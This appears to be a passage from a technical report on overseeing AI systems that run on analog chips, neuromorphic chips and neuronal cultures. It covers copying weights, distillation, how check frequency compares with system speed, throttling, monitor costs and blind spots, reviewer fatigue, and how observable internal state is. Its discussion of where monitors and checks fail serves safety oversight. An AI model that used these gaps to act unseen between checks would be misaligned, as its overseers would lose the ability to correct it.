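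The chip still does not match the file exactly. Noise and drift affect any stored conductance, and the converters that turn the currents back into numbers round the results and cap the largest values.

In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated what this does to language models. One day after programming, the simulated devices held each weight with an effective precision of about 4 bits, or 16 distinguishable levels. On arrays of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, averaged 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, down from 74.4% and close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

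The established remedy is hardware-aware training, in which engineers simulate hardware errors while they train the network so that it learns weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. The drawback is the amount of training it takes. Karfakis and Gupta point out that Büchel and colleagues used billions of tokens to train their "analog foundation models" in 2025.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the weights are laid out. A few large weights force the whole array to use a coarse scale, which magnifies the effect of every error in conductance. So they multiply the weight matrix W by a rotation matrix R that spreads large values out. Four weights of 10, 0, 0 and 0, for instance, can become 5, 5, 5 and 5. The chip stores RW, and a digital circuit reverses the rotation afterwards:

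R<sup>T</sup>(RW)x = Wx

The rotation would not change the result if the hardware made no errors, and it keeps the result much closer to the original when errors occur. Together with a similar rotation of the inputs and a correction for their average value, it brought Phi-4 back to 72.2%, with less than 1% more operations.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the large matrix multiplications of two language models on a cluster of 16 physical analog chips and did the remaining computation digitally. Llama-3-8B, which generates text from left to right, lost almost a third of its score on school mathematics problems, while LLaDA-8B lost about a tenth. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills in the tokens it is most confident about first, so an early hardware error has less chance of corrupting everything that follows.

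The table gives the accuracy of each model. The first three rows come from Karfakis and Gupta's simulations and the last two from Feng and colleagues' chips. The tests and noise levels vary, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Language model | Digital | Analog, weights unchanged | Analog, weights rotated | Analog, hardware-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | – |
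| Phi-3-mini | – | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | – | – |
| LLaDA-8B | 70.2% | 62.8% | – | – |

An overseer who tests only the digital model may therefore learn little about the chip. In the worst case in the table, the digital model is competent but the analog version performs little better than guessing. It is better to test the model on a chip of the same type, or in a simulation with realistic errors.

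Two chips programmed from the same file also differ from each other. Part of the error comes from the design and is the same on every chip with that layout. The rest comes from small differences between individual devices. Feng and colleagues treat each programmed chip as having a fixed set of errors, which in simplified form gives

θ̃<sub>ij</sub> = θ<sub>ij</sub>(1 + σZ<sub>ij</sub>)

where θ is the weight in the file, σ the size of the error and Z a random number that stays the same for as long as the chip keeps its programming. A second chip has the same θ but a new Z. In their hardware test σ was 0.15, so a typical weight was about 15% away from the master, and the same weight on two chips would differ by about 21%. Some columns of the arrays are also defective, and software has to move the affected weights to spare columns, so even the layout can vary from one chip to the next.

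These differences do not build up from copy to copy, because each chip gets its weights from the file and not from another chip. Copies can also have similar overall scores. When Karfakis and Gupta repeated the Phi-3-mini simulation ten times, the standard deviation of the score was 0.9 percentage points with unchanged weights and 0.5 with rotated ones. But two chips with the same score may get different questions wrong. An overseer can treat them as copies when estimating how often a fault occurs, but should be more careful when predicting what one chip will do with one input.

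A chip also drifts from its own earlier state. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, image-recognition networks with rotated weights lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy in the five days after programming, while the accuracy of the unmodified versions collapsed. Operators can refresh a chip by rewriting its weights from the master. An auditor should record when the operator last did so, because the results of an audit on the day of programming may not hold a week later.

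### Chips that have learned on their own devices

A chip that learns by itself may have no master file. For example, suppose a connection needs an effective strength of 2.0. On chip A, the device delivers 1.3 times its nominal setting, so learning pushes the setting to about 1.54. The corresponding device on chip B delivers only 0.8 times its setting, so copying 1.54 to it gives a strength of about 1.23. Program-and-verify would avoid this by adjusting each device until it delivered 2.0, but someone would have to know that 2.0 was the target. In a large network, every copied connection would have this kind of error.

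The size of the problem depends on which errors the chip has learned to tolerate. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated language models that learn partly on analog arrays. They programmed the original weights once and kept them fixed. They then added two thin matrices alongside each large one and trained only the thin ones, whose product adds a small correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thin matrices contain about 0.4% as many weights.

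On noisy simulated hardware, a version of Llama with a billion weights scored 7.1 out of 100 on question answering before this training and at best 24.4 afterwards. The added weights had adapted to both the task and the hardware. But the simulated errors were mostly random noise and limited precision, which would be much the same on any chip of that type, so the learned weights would probably work on a second chip. They would be harder to move if they had compensated for large errors unique to the first chip.

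In this design, a digital circuit adds up small weight changes until they are big enough to write, then sends a whole number of pulses to the array. An operator who logged the pulses would have a record of every intended change to the weights, but not of how each device responded.

If no such record exists, an overseer might still recover the weights by measuring them. Applying a known voltage to one row of a crossbar and reading every column gives the effective strength of all the connections in that row. A 512 by 512 array, the size that Karfakis and Gupta simulate, would need 512 such measurements, each repeated several times to average out the noise. In the example above, the overseer would measure an effective strength of 2.0 on chip A and could then program that value into chip B. The saved measurements would serve as a master file for the chip that had learned by itself.

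Filippeschi and colleagues provide indirect support for this idea and show why it is harder than it sounds. They measured the effective weights of 16-by-16 arrays. When they activated neighbouring rows together, the current was lower than the sum of the rows' separate currents, because the rows interfere with each other electrically. A weight measured by itself was therefore slightly wrong for normal use. By modelling the interference, they doubled the ratio of signal to error in the measured weights.

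They worked with a small array that they understood well. A network with a trillion weights would fill almost four million arrays of 512 by 512. These could be measured in parallel, but only if the chip lets an overseer feed signals to each array separately and stop it from learning in the meantime. Measurement would be harder still for a self-assembled nanowire network, which has no rows and columns for singling out a junction. No capable system has learned entirely on its own analog devices, so we can only extrapolate about whether probing would work on one. For crossbars, at least, probing seems possible, but it would take a great deal of measurement and access that the chip may not provide.

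### Neuronal cultures

Neurons from the same cell line have nearly identical genes, but genes do not specify which cell connects to which. The connections depend on where the cells happen to land on the chip, how they grow and what activity they experience, so two cultures from the same vial are similar but not exact copies.

This variation affected the design of the navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They first put the input electrodes on one side of the chip and the output electrodes on the other. This worked poorly because neurons did not cover the chips evenly, so they moved the input to the middle. They also tested each combination of settings on several cultures at once and combined the scores, so that one unusual culture would not determine the result.

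The researchers' freezer holds a stock of untrained neurons. They froze cortical neurons on day 30 of growth and hippocampal neurons on day 40, at 3 million cells per millilitre, and used a thawed vial only if more than 90% of its cells were alive. At 200,000 cells per chip, a millilitre would supply about 15 chips, minus losses. The network that later played the game formed on the chip as the culture matured, and any learning came after that. The frozen stock therefore protects the laboratory against running out of neurons, but not against losing a trained culture.

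Stimulation settings are easier to transfer. The best ones reportedly worked on other cultures too, though Zhou and colleagues leave open how far this extends. They chose the settings by their combined scores, which already favoured those that worked on more than one culture. Performance was still highest when each culture had the settings that suited it best.

Sibling cultures trained with the same settings are still useful for some of the purposes for which an overseer wants copies. They can undergo destructive tests, and they show how cultures of this kind usually behave. They are less good at predicting the behaviour of one particular culture. Suppose that similarly trained cultures vary around their average with a standard deviation s. If the overseer tests n siblings and uses their average as a prediction for the original, the typical error is

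s√(1 + 1/n)

With five siblings this is about 1.1s, and with a hundred it is still slightly more than s. Siblings beyond the first few hardly improve the prediction.

A complete map of a culture's connections would not be enough to copy it either. In the interview with Bartlett, Hinton says that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. A usable copy would need neurons with the same wiring and the same individual properties, which no laboratory can build. A detailed digital simulation might not need matching cells, but someone would have to measure how each neuron responds as well as what it connects to.

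### Distillation

An overseer who cannot copy a system's weights may still be able to copy its behaviour. In distillation, one system (the teacher) answers many questions, and a second system (the student) learns to give the same answers. The student can be an ordinary digital network whatever the teacher is made of, and the overseer can then copy the student without limit.

The student learns more from each question if it sees more than the final answer. A digital teacher can supply its scores for every possible next token, and these show which alternatives were nearly as good. For a culture, the richer signal would be the spikes at each electrode. When a culture chooses among four digits, the decoded choice carries at most 2 bits, while the recording from 60 electrodes may carry much more.

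Living teachers are also slow. At the pace of the digit experiment, a culture would respond to about 4,000 inputs a day, or some 720,000 in six months. That may be enough for a toy task, but collecting a billion responses would take almost 700 years. The culture would also keep changing during the collection, so the student would learn a blend of the teacher's earlier and later behavior.

Using a second culture as the student would be harder, because experimenters can't set its connections directly and can only give it feedback. Even in the best runs of the navigation task, cultures were choosing the right one of three actions only 53% of the time by the end.

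Distillation reproduces only the behavior that appears in the teacher's answers. If the teacher misbehaves on one input in a million, 100,000 random questions have less than a 10% chance of including such an input, and the student would probably seem harmless. The student may also reach the same answers by a different internal route, in which case examining it would not show an overseer how the teacher works. The student also may not keep learning as the teacher would, so their behavior may diverge once they are in use.

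For these reasons, a student is a poor backup and an unsafe basis for concluding that the teacher has no rare faults. It is better suited to rehearsing tests before the overseer tries them on the original, and it can also be a fixed point of comparison. If a culture's answers to a standard set of questions used to match its student's and no longer do, the culture, its electrodes or its decoder must have changed.

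## Matching the speed of checks to the speed of the system

A system that passed its tests can still go wrong in use, so an overseer has to keep checking it. How often depends on how much the system can do between two checks. The actions that matter most are consequential ones, which change something outside the system and are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. Suppose that N copies each take r consequential actions an hour, that the overseer checks every T hours, and that reviewing the findings and stepping in takes another D hours. The number of actions the copies can take before anyone intervenes is then at most

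E = N r (T + D)

If 100 copies each take 5 such actions an hour, checks run every two hours and a review takes an hour, E is 1,500. Faster hardware affects E only if it raises r or lets the operator run more copies.

### From switching speed to decisions

Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, report that human neurons can send at most about 338 signals a second, while Nvidia's A100 graphics processor runs at 1.6 billion clock cycles a second. The processor's rate is almost five million times the neuron's maximum, and the gap is larger for a typical neuron, which fires well below that maximum. Nanowire networks can carry up to a billion signals a second.

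These rates are a poor guide to how fast a system acts, because a single decision takes a great many switching events. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists an output speed of 62.2 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis lists 71.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A processor with the A100's clock speed goes through more than 20 million cycles in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to write one token. Rager and Webster knew of no method that trains a nanowire network purely by changing its wires and junctions, so the billion signals a second cannot yet be converted into a decision speed.

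The same language model can also run at very different speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reports that the start-up Taalas runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second on a chip it built specifically for that model.

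IBM's digital neuromorphic chip, NorthPole, falls within this range. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at just under a millisecond per token for each user. The server handled 28 users at once and produced 28,356 tokens a second in total. A model with 8 billion weights needed 84 cards and took 2.8 milliseconds per token.

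| System | What it produces | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronal culture on a CL1, navigation task | one move | 6 or 12 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | one token | 16 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra | one token | 14 ms |
| Model with 8 billion weights on NorthPole | one token | 2.8 ms |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | one token | 1.3 ms |
| Model with 3 billion weights on NorthPole | one token | just under 1 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | one token | 0.06 ms |

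*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) compares NorthPole's 0.988 milliseconds with 2.46 milliseconds for Nvidia's H100, a conventional graphics processor. The comparison sets 16 NorthPole cards against a single H100, so it does not show that one neuromorphic chip is faster than one conventional chip. The Taalas chip is faster than both while running a larger model. An overseer therefore cannot infer a system's speed from its type of chip and should measure the speed instead.

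BrainScaleS-2 is a special case because its analog circuits run about a thousand times faster than the biological neurons they imitate. A day's worth of neural activity takes less than a minute and a half on the chip. If the chip is also learning, the equivalent of about six weeks of biological learning takes place between an overseer's hourly inspections.

A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in five or six tokens a second, so even the slower language models write more than ten times as fast as anyone can read. But most tokens are not actions. An agent may write thousands of them before taking one action that matters. Time per task is often a more useful measure, and it depends on more than token speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model averages 19.2 minutes per task in the company's benchmark index, compared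 with a median of 12.6 minutes for similar models, although it writes fewer tokens than the median model.

Task times can also change suddenly when an operator switches models. In simulations of computer-use tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra roughly 40. If an operator switched from Sol to Astra and kept the same schedule of checks, the system would finish almost twice as many tasks between checks.

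### Ten thousand agents at once

The number of copies can matter much more than the speed of each. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) adds that the agents found a solution about 88 hours after the first one started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

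Together the agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, but each wrote only about 41, which is slower than an ordinary chat with a current model. The figure per agent is rough because the number of agents changed during the run. A single agent at the Ultrafast speed of 750 tokens a second would have needed five and a half years to write as much as the group did. Keeping up with the group would have required more than 70,000 people reading without a break. Eight or nine new messages arrived every second.

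The agents nevertheless had few opportunities to do anything consequential. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI states that it kept them isolated and monitored. In the formula, N was very large but r was probably close to zero. If each agent had been allowed to send emails and had sent one an hour, a reviewer checking hourly would have found 10,000 already sent.

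### The pace of a neuronal culture

At the other extreme is the navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a culture steered an agent towards food. The equipment divides time into ticks and stimulates the neurons for a set number of ticks before it decodes a move. Feedback then lasts twice as long as the stimulation did. With k ticks per step and f ticks per second, each step takes

k/f + 2k/f = 3k/f seconds

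The best settings all used four ticks per step, at one or two ticks a second, so a step took 12 or 6 seconds. A culture at this pace makes 300 or 600 moves an hour, and one person could watch every move. Feedback takes up two-thirds of each step, and a culture might not need it once it has finished learning.

The experimenters chose this pace. In the settings they screened, a step could take from 1.5 to 24 seconds, and the faster settings tended to score better in the first stage of the search. Running many cultures at once would also remove much of the advantage that slowness gives an overseer. If the 20 units in the Singapore rack all played at the chosen pace, together they would make a move every 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. By extrapolation, a capable living system made of many cultures could be too fast for human reviewers even if each culture was slow.

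### Slow systems are also slow to test

If a system fails in 1% of independent trials, an overseer needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the 3/n rule. The exact figure is 299, the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is below 0.05.

In the navigation experiment, a trial of this kind could be one episode of 30 steps followed by the usual two-minute rest. Each trial would take 5 minutes at the faster pace and 8 at the slower one, so 299 trials would occupy one culture for about 25 to 40 hours. Leaving out the rests would reduce this to about 15 to 30 hours, but each trial would be more likely to affect the next.

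Even with the rests, one trial may still affect the next, so failures may come in clusters. If half of all failures were followed immediately by another, with the overall rate still at 1%, the runs without failures would be longer, and the overseer would need about 600 trials, or 50 to 80 hours. If the culture kept learning, its failure rate might also change during the test, and the result would be an average over states the culture was no longer in.

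A single trial of GPT-6 Astra is slower. At 19.2 minutes per task, 299 tasks in a row would take four days. But an overseer can run 299 copies at once and have most of the results within about half an hour. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost of $6.24 per task, so the whole test would cost less than $1,900. An overseer can also divide trials among sibling cultures, though these are not exact copies.

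### Throttling

Throttling means slowing a system so that checks can keep up. An operator can run fewer copies or limit how often each may take a consequential action. In the first example, reducing E from 1,500 to 50 without faster checks would mean limiting each of the 100 copies to one consequential action every six hours instead of five an hour. If the operator could cut checking and review from three hours to 18 minutes, each copy could take one every 36 minutes and E would still be 50.

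The limit works best when it applies to actions, because a limit on tokens also slows harmless work. An agent that has to wait before it sends a payment can still read invoices and prepare the next payment. But a limit on the number of payments allows one of $10 million as readily as one of $10, so the operator also needs to limit the total amount. For the most serious actions, the system can wait for a person's approval every time, so that none goes unchecked.

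The main drawback of making a system wait for checks is lost output, and in some jobs the delay is itself dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, cannot wait for approval to brake. In such cases the overseer has to do most of the checking before the system goes into use, and afterwards rely only on a fast automatic safeguard, such as a separate emergency brake.

Chips that learn while in use need a different kind of throttle, because their behaviour may change even if they act slowly. Kashif and colleagues propose monitoring the share of weights that change in a given period:

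WTR = ΔW<sub>flags</sub> / W<sub>total</sub>

Here ΔW<sub>flags</sub> is the number of weights the chip has marked as modified and W<sub>total</sub> is the number of connections. They explain that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a connection, so the overseer does not have to read out the weights. On a Loihi 2 chip with all 120 million connections in use, 1.2 million modified weights would give a ratio of 1%. A sudden rise in this ratio could mean that the chip is adapting to new conditions or that someone has tampered with it. The operator could then slow the chip down or isolate it.

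Kashif and colleagues do not test this proposal. The ratio takes little computation, but it counts a tiny change and a large one equally. A few changed weights could also alter an important behaviour without raising the ratio much. A low ratio is therefore a reason to postpone a full test, but skipping it altogether would be risky.

Neuronal cultures have no such flags, and throttling could make them harder to check. If an operator made a culture wait an hour between moves, its neurons would keep changing during that hour. The overseer would have fewer moves to review, but the culture would have changed more between them.

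### Automated checks

Instead of slowing the system, overseers can speed up the checks, usually by having software do most of them. This works best when there is an exact test of the result. After the Navier–Stokes agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate their proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and have it checked. Nobody had to read the 130 billion tokens to know that the proof was correct. But Lean checks only the proof, so an overseer would have had to look at what the agents did during the 88 hours to find out whether any of them had tried to get around its restrictions.

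A second language model could read everything for that purpose. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, writing 130 billion tokens costs $6.5 million and having a monitor read them once costs $1.3 million, so monitoring would add about 20%, plus the cost of whatever the monitor writes. At $2 per million tokens, the median reading price among comparable models, one reading would cost $260,000, but a weaker monitor may miss problems that a stronger one would notice. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots.

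False alarms also take up people's time. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 2.7 million messages, there would be 2,700 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would keep two or three people busy for the whole 88 hours. At one in a hundred, it would take about 26 people. An overseer can reduce this work by having a more capable model review the alarms first, but that model might dismiss a real one.

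Checking a random sample takes even less work. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs 60 times, but only a 5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. Sampling therefore suits frequent, minor faults, while every action that could do serious harm the first time it happens needs a check.

### Signs that checks have fallen behind

A growing backlog is the clearest sign that checks are too slow. Suppose a system takes 600 actions an hour, the faster culture's pace, and reviewers check 500. After eight hours, 800 actions are waiting, and a new one will wait more than an hour and a half for review. The age of the oldest unchecked action is a better warning than the number of checks completed, which may be high even as the backlog grows.

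Reviewers under pressure can also keep the backlog down by looking less carefully, so that they spend less time on each item and approve almost everything. The overseer can test for this by slipping known faults into the queue and recording how many the reviewers catch and how long they take. Another bad sign is that users regularly report problems before the checks find them.

Sometimes a system changes before a test is finished. During the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model as soon as one became available. An overseer who depends on behavioural tests would have to repeat them on the new version before allowing the switch, which might delay the work by hours.

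A neuronal culture can change during a test without anyone installing a new version. After a test of 25 to 40 hours, the overseer can repeat the first few dozen trials and compare the scores. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the culture has changed too quickly for the test to measure it. A shorter test would describe the culture's current state better but would miss more of the rare failures.

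## Reading the internal state

Repeating a test can reveal that a system has changed, but only once the change affects its behavior. An overseer who can measure the system's internal state may notice the change sooner, depending on how much of that state the equipment can record, how precisely, and whether recording alters the system. Interpreting the measurements is a separate task.

### Observability and controllability

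Control theory has an exact test of whether a set of measurements is sufficient. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined two properties of systems that, in their simplest form, follow these equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers such as the activity of each neuron. The matrix A determines how the state at one step leads to the next. The input u is the stimulation, and B determines how strongly it reaches each neuron. The output y is the recording, and C determines how strongly each electrode picks up each neuron.

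The system is observable if the inputs and recordings together determine the state. It is controllable, in control theory's narrow sense, if inputs can drive it from any state to any other. Each property has a test:

- observable: the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CA<sup>n−1</sup> has rank n
- controllable: the matrix with columns B, AB, …, A<sup>n−1</sup>B has rank n

The rank is the largest number of rows (or columns) of which none is a combination of the others.

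Take two neurons with no connection between them. At each step the activity of the first falls to 90% of its previous value and that of the second to 50%, so A = diag(0.9, 0.5). One electrode picks up both equally, so C = [1 1]. If it reads 10 and then 7.4, without any stimulation, the overseer can write

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> = 10

0.9x<sub>1</sub> + 0.5x<sub>2</sub> = 7.4

and find that the neurons started at 6 and 4. The rows [1 1] and [0.9 0.5] are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. An electrode that picks up only the first neuron has C = [1 0]. The rows are then [1 0] and [0.9 0], the rank is 1, and the second neuron could have any value at all without changing the recording. Stimulation works the same way. An electrode that reaches both neurons can steer them to any pair of values in two steps, but one that reaches only the first has no influence on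 the second.

Connections can make a hidden neuron observable. If the second neuron adds 0.2 of its activity to the first at each step, the rows for C = [1 0] become [1 0] and [0.9 0.2], and the rank is 2. The overseer can then work out the second neuron's activity from its effect on the first. In principle, the overseer does not need an electrode for every neuron.

In practice, noise in the readings makes the estimate of the internal state less accurate. In the first example, an error of 0.1 in the second reading shifts the estimate for the first neuron by 0.25. If the two neurons decayed to 90% and 89%, the system would still pass the rank test, but the same error would shift the estimate by 10.

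Real networks are also nonlinear, so a recording may be enough to determine the state for some states and inputs but not for others. For example, a neuron that stays just below its firing threshold and one that is completely quiet both produce no spikes, so an electrode that detects only spikes cannot distinguish them. The calculation also requires A, which is unknown for a neuronal culture and changes as the culture learns.

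### Digital chips

An overseer with full access to a digital model can read every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input) exactly and without changing them. The overseer can also set any of these numbers to a chosen value. Customers who use a model through an online service normally see only its outputs, but this is the operator's choice and not a limit of the hardware.

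The practical limit is the amount of data. Suppose each of a language model's 80 layers passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. Recording these numbers alone takes 1.3 megabytes per token. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. For a model of this size, recording these numbers for that many tokens would take about 170 petabytes, while the text itself, at four bytes per token, would take about 520 gigabytes.

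Recording also slows the model down, because the program has to write out intermediate results that could otherwise stay in the processor. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) explains that moving data can take more energy than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore avoid writing out these results by fusing several operations into one.

An overseer can store the text and the weights instead of the activations, and recompute the activations when needed. Feeding the same tokens through the same weights reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. Unlike the overseer of an analog or living system, this overseer can therefore wait until after an incident to decide which parts of the network to examine.

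### Neuromorphic chips

Digital neuromorphic chips also hold exact values but have limited ways to send them out. *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) describes probes on Intel's first Loihi chip that record a neuron's spikes, voltage and input current, and reports that using them affects the chip's performance.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit in a simulation of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 chips. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons but had only 992 spike counters. The researchers gave each core one counter and attached the sending neuron's number to every spike. If two neurons on a core fired in the same time step, the counter registered both spikes but kept only the latest neuron number.

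They lost less than 0.1% of the spike data this way, in a test in which only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. A busier network would lose far more. If all of the roughly 96 neurons on a core fired at random 40 times a second, the highest background rate in the study, the counter would lose the identity of about 17% of spikes with 0.1-millisecond time steps and about three-quarters with 1-millisecond steps.

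The counters also slowed the chips significantly, so Wang and colleagues left them out when they measured speed. Published speeds for other neuromorphic systems may likewise not apply when recording is switched on.

Another option is to simulate the chip on a conventional computer and read the simulation. When Wang and colleagues built the chip's approximations, such as its cap on large weights, into a simulation, the average firing rates matched those on the chip. Researchers can read the entire simulated state, but the simulation runs far more slowly than the hardware.

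Analog values must pass through a converter before anyone can record them. Precise converters need a lot of space and energy, as Karfakis and Gupta explain, so designers tend to use coarse ones. When an analog chip runs a language model, however, each array's output is converted to a digital number before the next layer receives it. An overseer can therefore log exactly what each layer received, even though the analog arithmetic that produced it was approximate.

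The weights inside the array are harder to read. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, built devices that store a weight as the proportion of crystalline to glassy material in a tiny film. They read the devices at 0.1 volts, which is too weak to melt the film and change the weight. Their array achieved an effective precision of more than 5 bits, or 32 distinguishable levels, while similar systems typically compute with 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 levels.

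Temperature also affects the readings. Warming from 25 to 35 °C would raise the conductance of the glassy material by about 44%, and that of the new device, which has a stabilising layer, by about 13%, based on the activation energies that Syed and colleagues measured. An overseer who compares readings from different days should therefore record the chip's temperature with each one.

BrainScaleS-2 keeps the state of its neurons analog. The chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 connections (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022, *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*). One set of converters reads many circuits in parallel, and a separate converter records single neurons in finer detail. *Demonstrating Analog Inference on the BrainScaleS-2 Mobile System* (2021) reports 1,024 parallel channels, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian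 Neural Networks* (2025) gives their precision as 8 bits, or 256 levels.

The older BrainScaleS system, which fills a whole silicon wafer, has up to 200,000 neurons. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that the system can record the voltages of only 12 neurons at once. Spikes are easier to record because they are already digital, but they arrive quickly. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes a separate 512-megabyte memory that can take in up to 250 million spikes a second. At that rate and four bytes per spike, the memory would be full after half a second.

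The operator of an analog chip has to choose in advance what to record. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can interrupt the dynamics of BrainScaleS-2 or repeat them exactly, so an unrecorded voltage is lost.

Even a complete voltage recording may not be enough to determine all of a circuit's settings. Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, stimulated a single neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-2 for one millisecond and recorded its response. They trained a neural network on 600,000 such recordings to estimate seven of the circuit's settings, then tested it on a recording made with known settings. The estimates for several settings clustered near the true values, but those for one, which controls how much each spike dampens later activity, covered a broad range. Two other settings could partly compensate for each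 other, so different combinations of them fitted the recording.

Kaiser and colleagues also repeated the experiment with identical settings. The voltages looked similar each time, but the spike times drifted apart. An overseer can look up the settings on this chip because they come from digital memory. In a nanowire network or a culture, nobody chose the settings, so the overseer would have to accept the range of estimates or try to narrow it with other kinds of stimulation.

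On-chip learning can also prevent an overseer from reading a consistent set of weights. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes two small processors on BrainScaleS-2 that can read analog values and change the 6-bit weights while a network runs. The weights total less than 100 kilobytes, and Müller and colleagues report that completely reconfiguring the chip takes around 100 milliseconds. If reading the weights takes as long as reconfiguring the chip, the chip runs through the equivalent of about 100 seconds of biological activity during the readout, and the first weights may have changed before the last ones arrive. To get a consistent set, the overseer would have to switch learning off during the readout or have the processors log every change they make.

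### Neuronal cultures

The mixed cultures of Zhou and colleagues had 200,000 neurons on 60 electrodes, or about 3,300 neurons per electrode. Each electrode records fewer than that, mainly the nearest cells, because the signal of a spike falls off roughly exponentially with distance (Schröter, Cardes and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*). Most of the culture therefore goes unrecorded. In Kalman's terms, C has 60 rows, while the state has at least 200,000 entries for the neurons and many more for their connections.

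A neuron that no electrode picks up may still be important. Schröter and colleagues describe "leader neurons", any one of which can set off a burst of activity across a whole network when stimulated. If the electrodes cover 1% of a culture, they have about a 1% chance of covering any particular leader.

High-density arrays record much more. Schröter and colleagues describe one with 236,880 electrodes on about a third of a square centimetre, more electrodes than the culture has neurons. It can sample each of 33,840 channels 70,000 times a second, or all its electrodes 10,000 times a second. Sampling all the electrodes produces more than 70 gigabits a second, or about 750 terabytes a day, compared with about 130 gigabytes a day from sixty ordinary channels.

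Recording from more channels at once usually makes each channel noisier. Arrays that read every electrode typically have a noise level of 10 to 20 microvolts, compared with 2 to 3 microvolts for arrays that connect a few selected electrodes to better amplifiers. Too many circuits can also give off enough heat to harm the cells. Otherwise, recording spikes from outside the cells disturbs them very little.

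Recording from outside a neuron normally misses the small voltage changes that other neurons cause in it without making it fire. The established way to measure these changes is patch clamping, in which an experimenter attaches a fine glass tube to a cell. Harvard University's *Neurons on device* (2019) puts the limit of patch clamping at about 10 cells at a time.

Microhole arrays extend this to thousands of cells by using a current to open the membrane above each electrode. Schröter and colleagues report that one such array gained access to the inside of cells at an average of 3,685 of its 4,096 electrodes and kept it for more than half an hour. *Network intracellular recording and synaptic connection mapping with a microhole electrode array* (2025) reports using a 4,096-channel array to map more than 70,000 plausible connections from over 2,000 neurons, with an error of about 5%. This is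 the closest anyone has come to mapping the connections in a living culture, but it captures only about half an hour of activity and requires making holes in the cells.

Imaging lets experimenters see which cells are active. In calcium imaging, the neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows in, as it does after a spike. The signal smooths out rapid bursts and obscures the exact timing of spikes (Wang, Gordon et al., 2025, *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*). Voltage imaging uses a protein that responds to the membrane voltage. It can follow changes within a millisecond, including those too small to cause a spike, but it usually covers fewer cells because each very short exposure collects little light.

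Both methods generally require genetically modified neurons, and the light can damage the cells, so these methods are better suited to occasional inspections than to continuous monitoring. Transparent electrodes, made of graphene for example, allow experimenters to record electrically and optically from the same cells. An overseer could use brief imaging sessions to find activity that the electrodes miss.

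### Organoids and dead tissue

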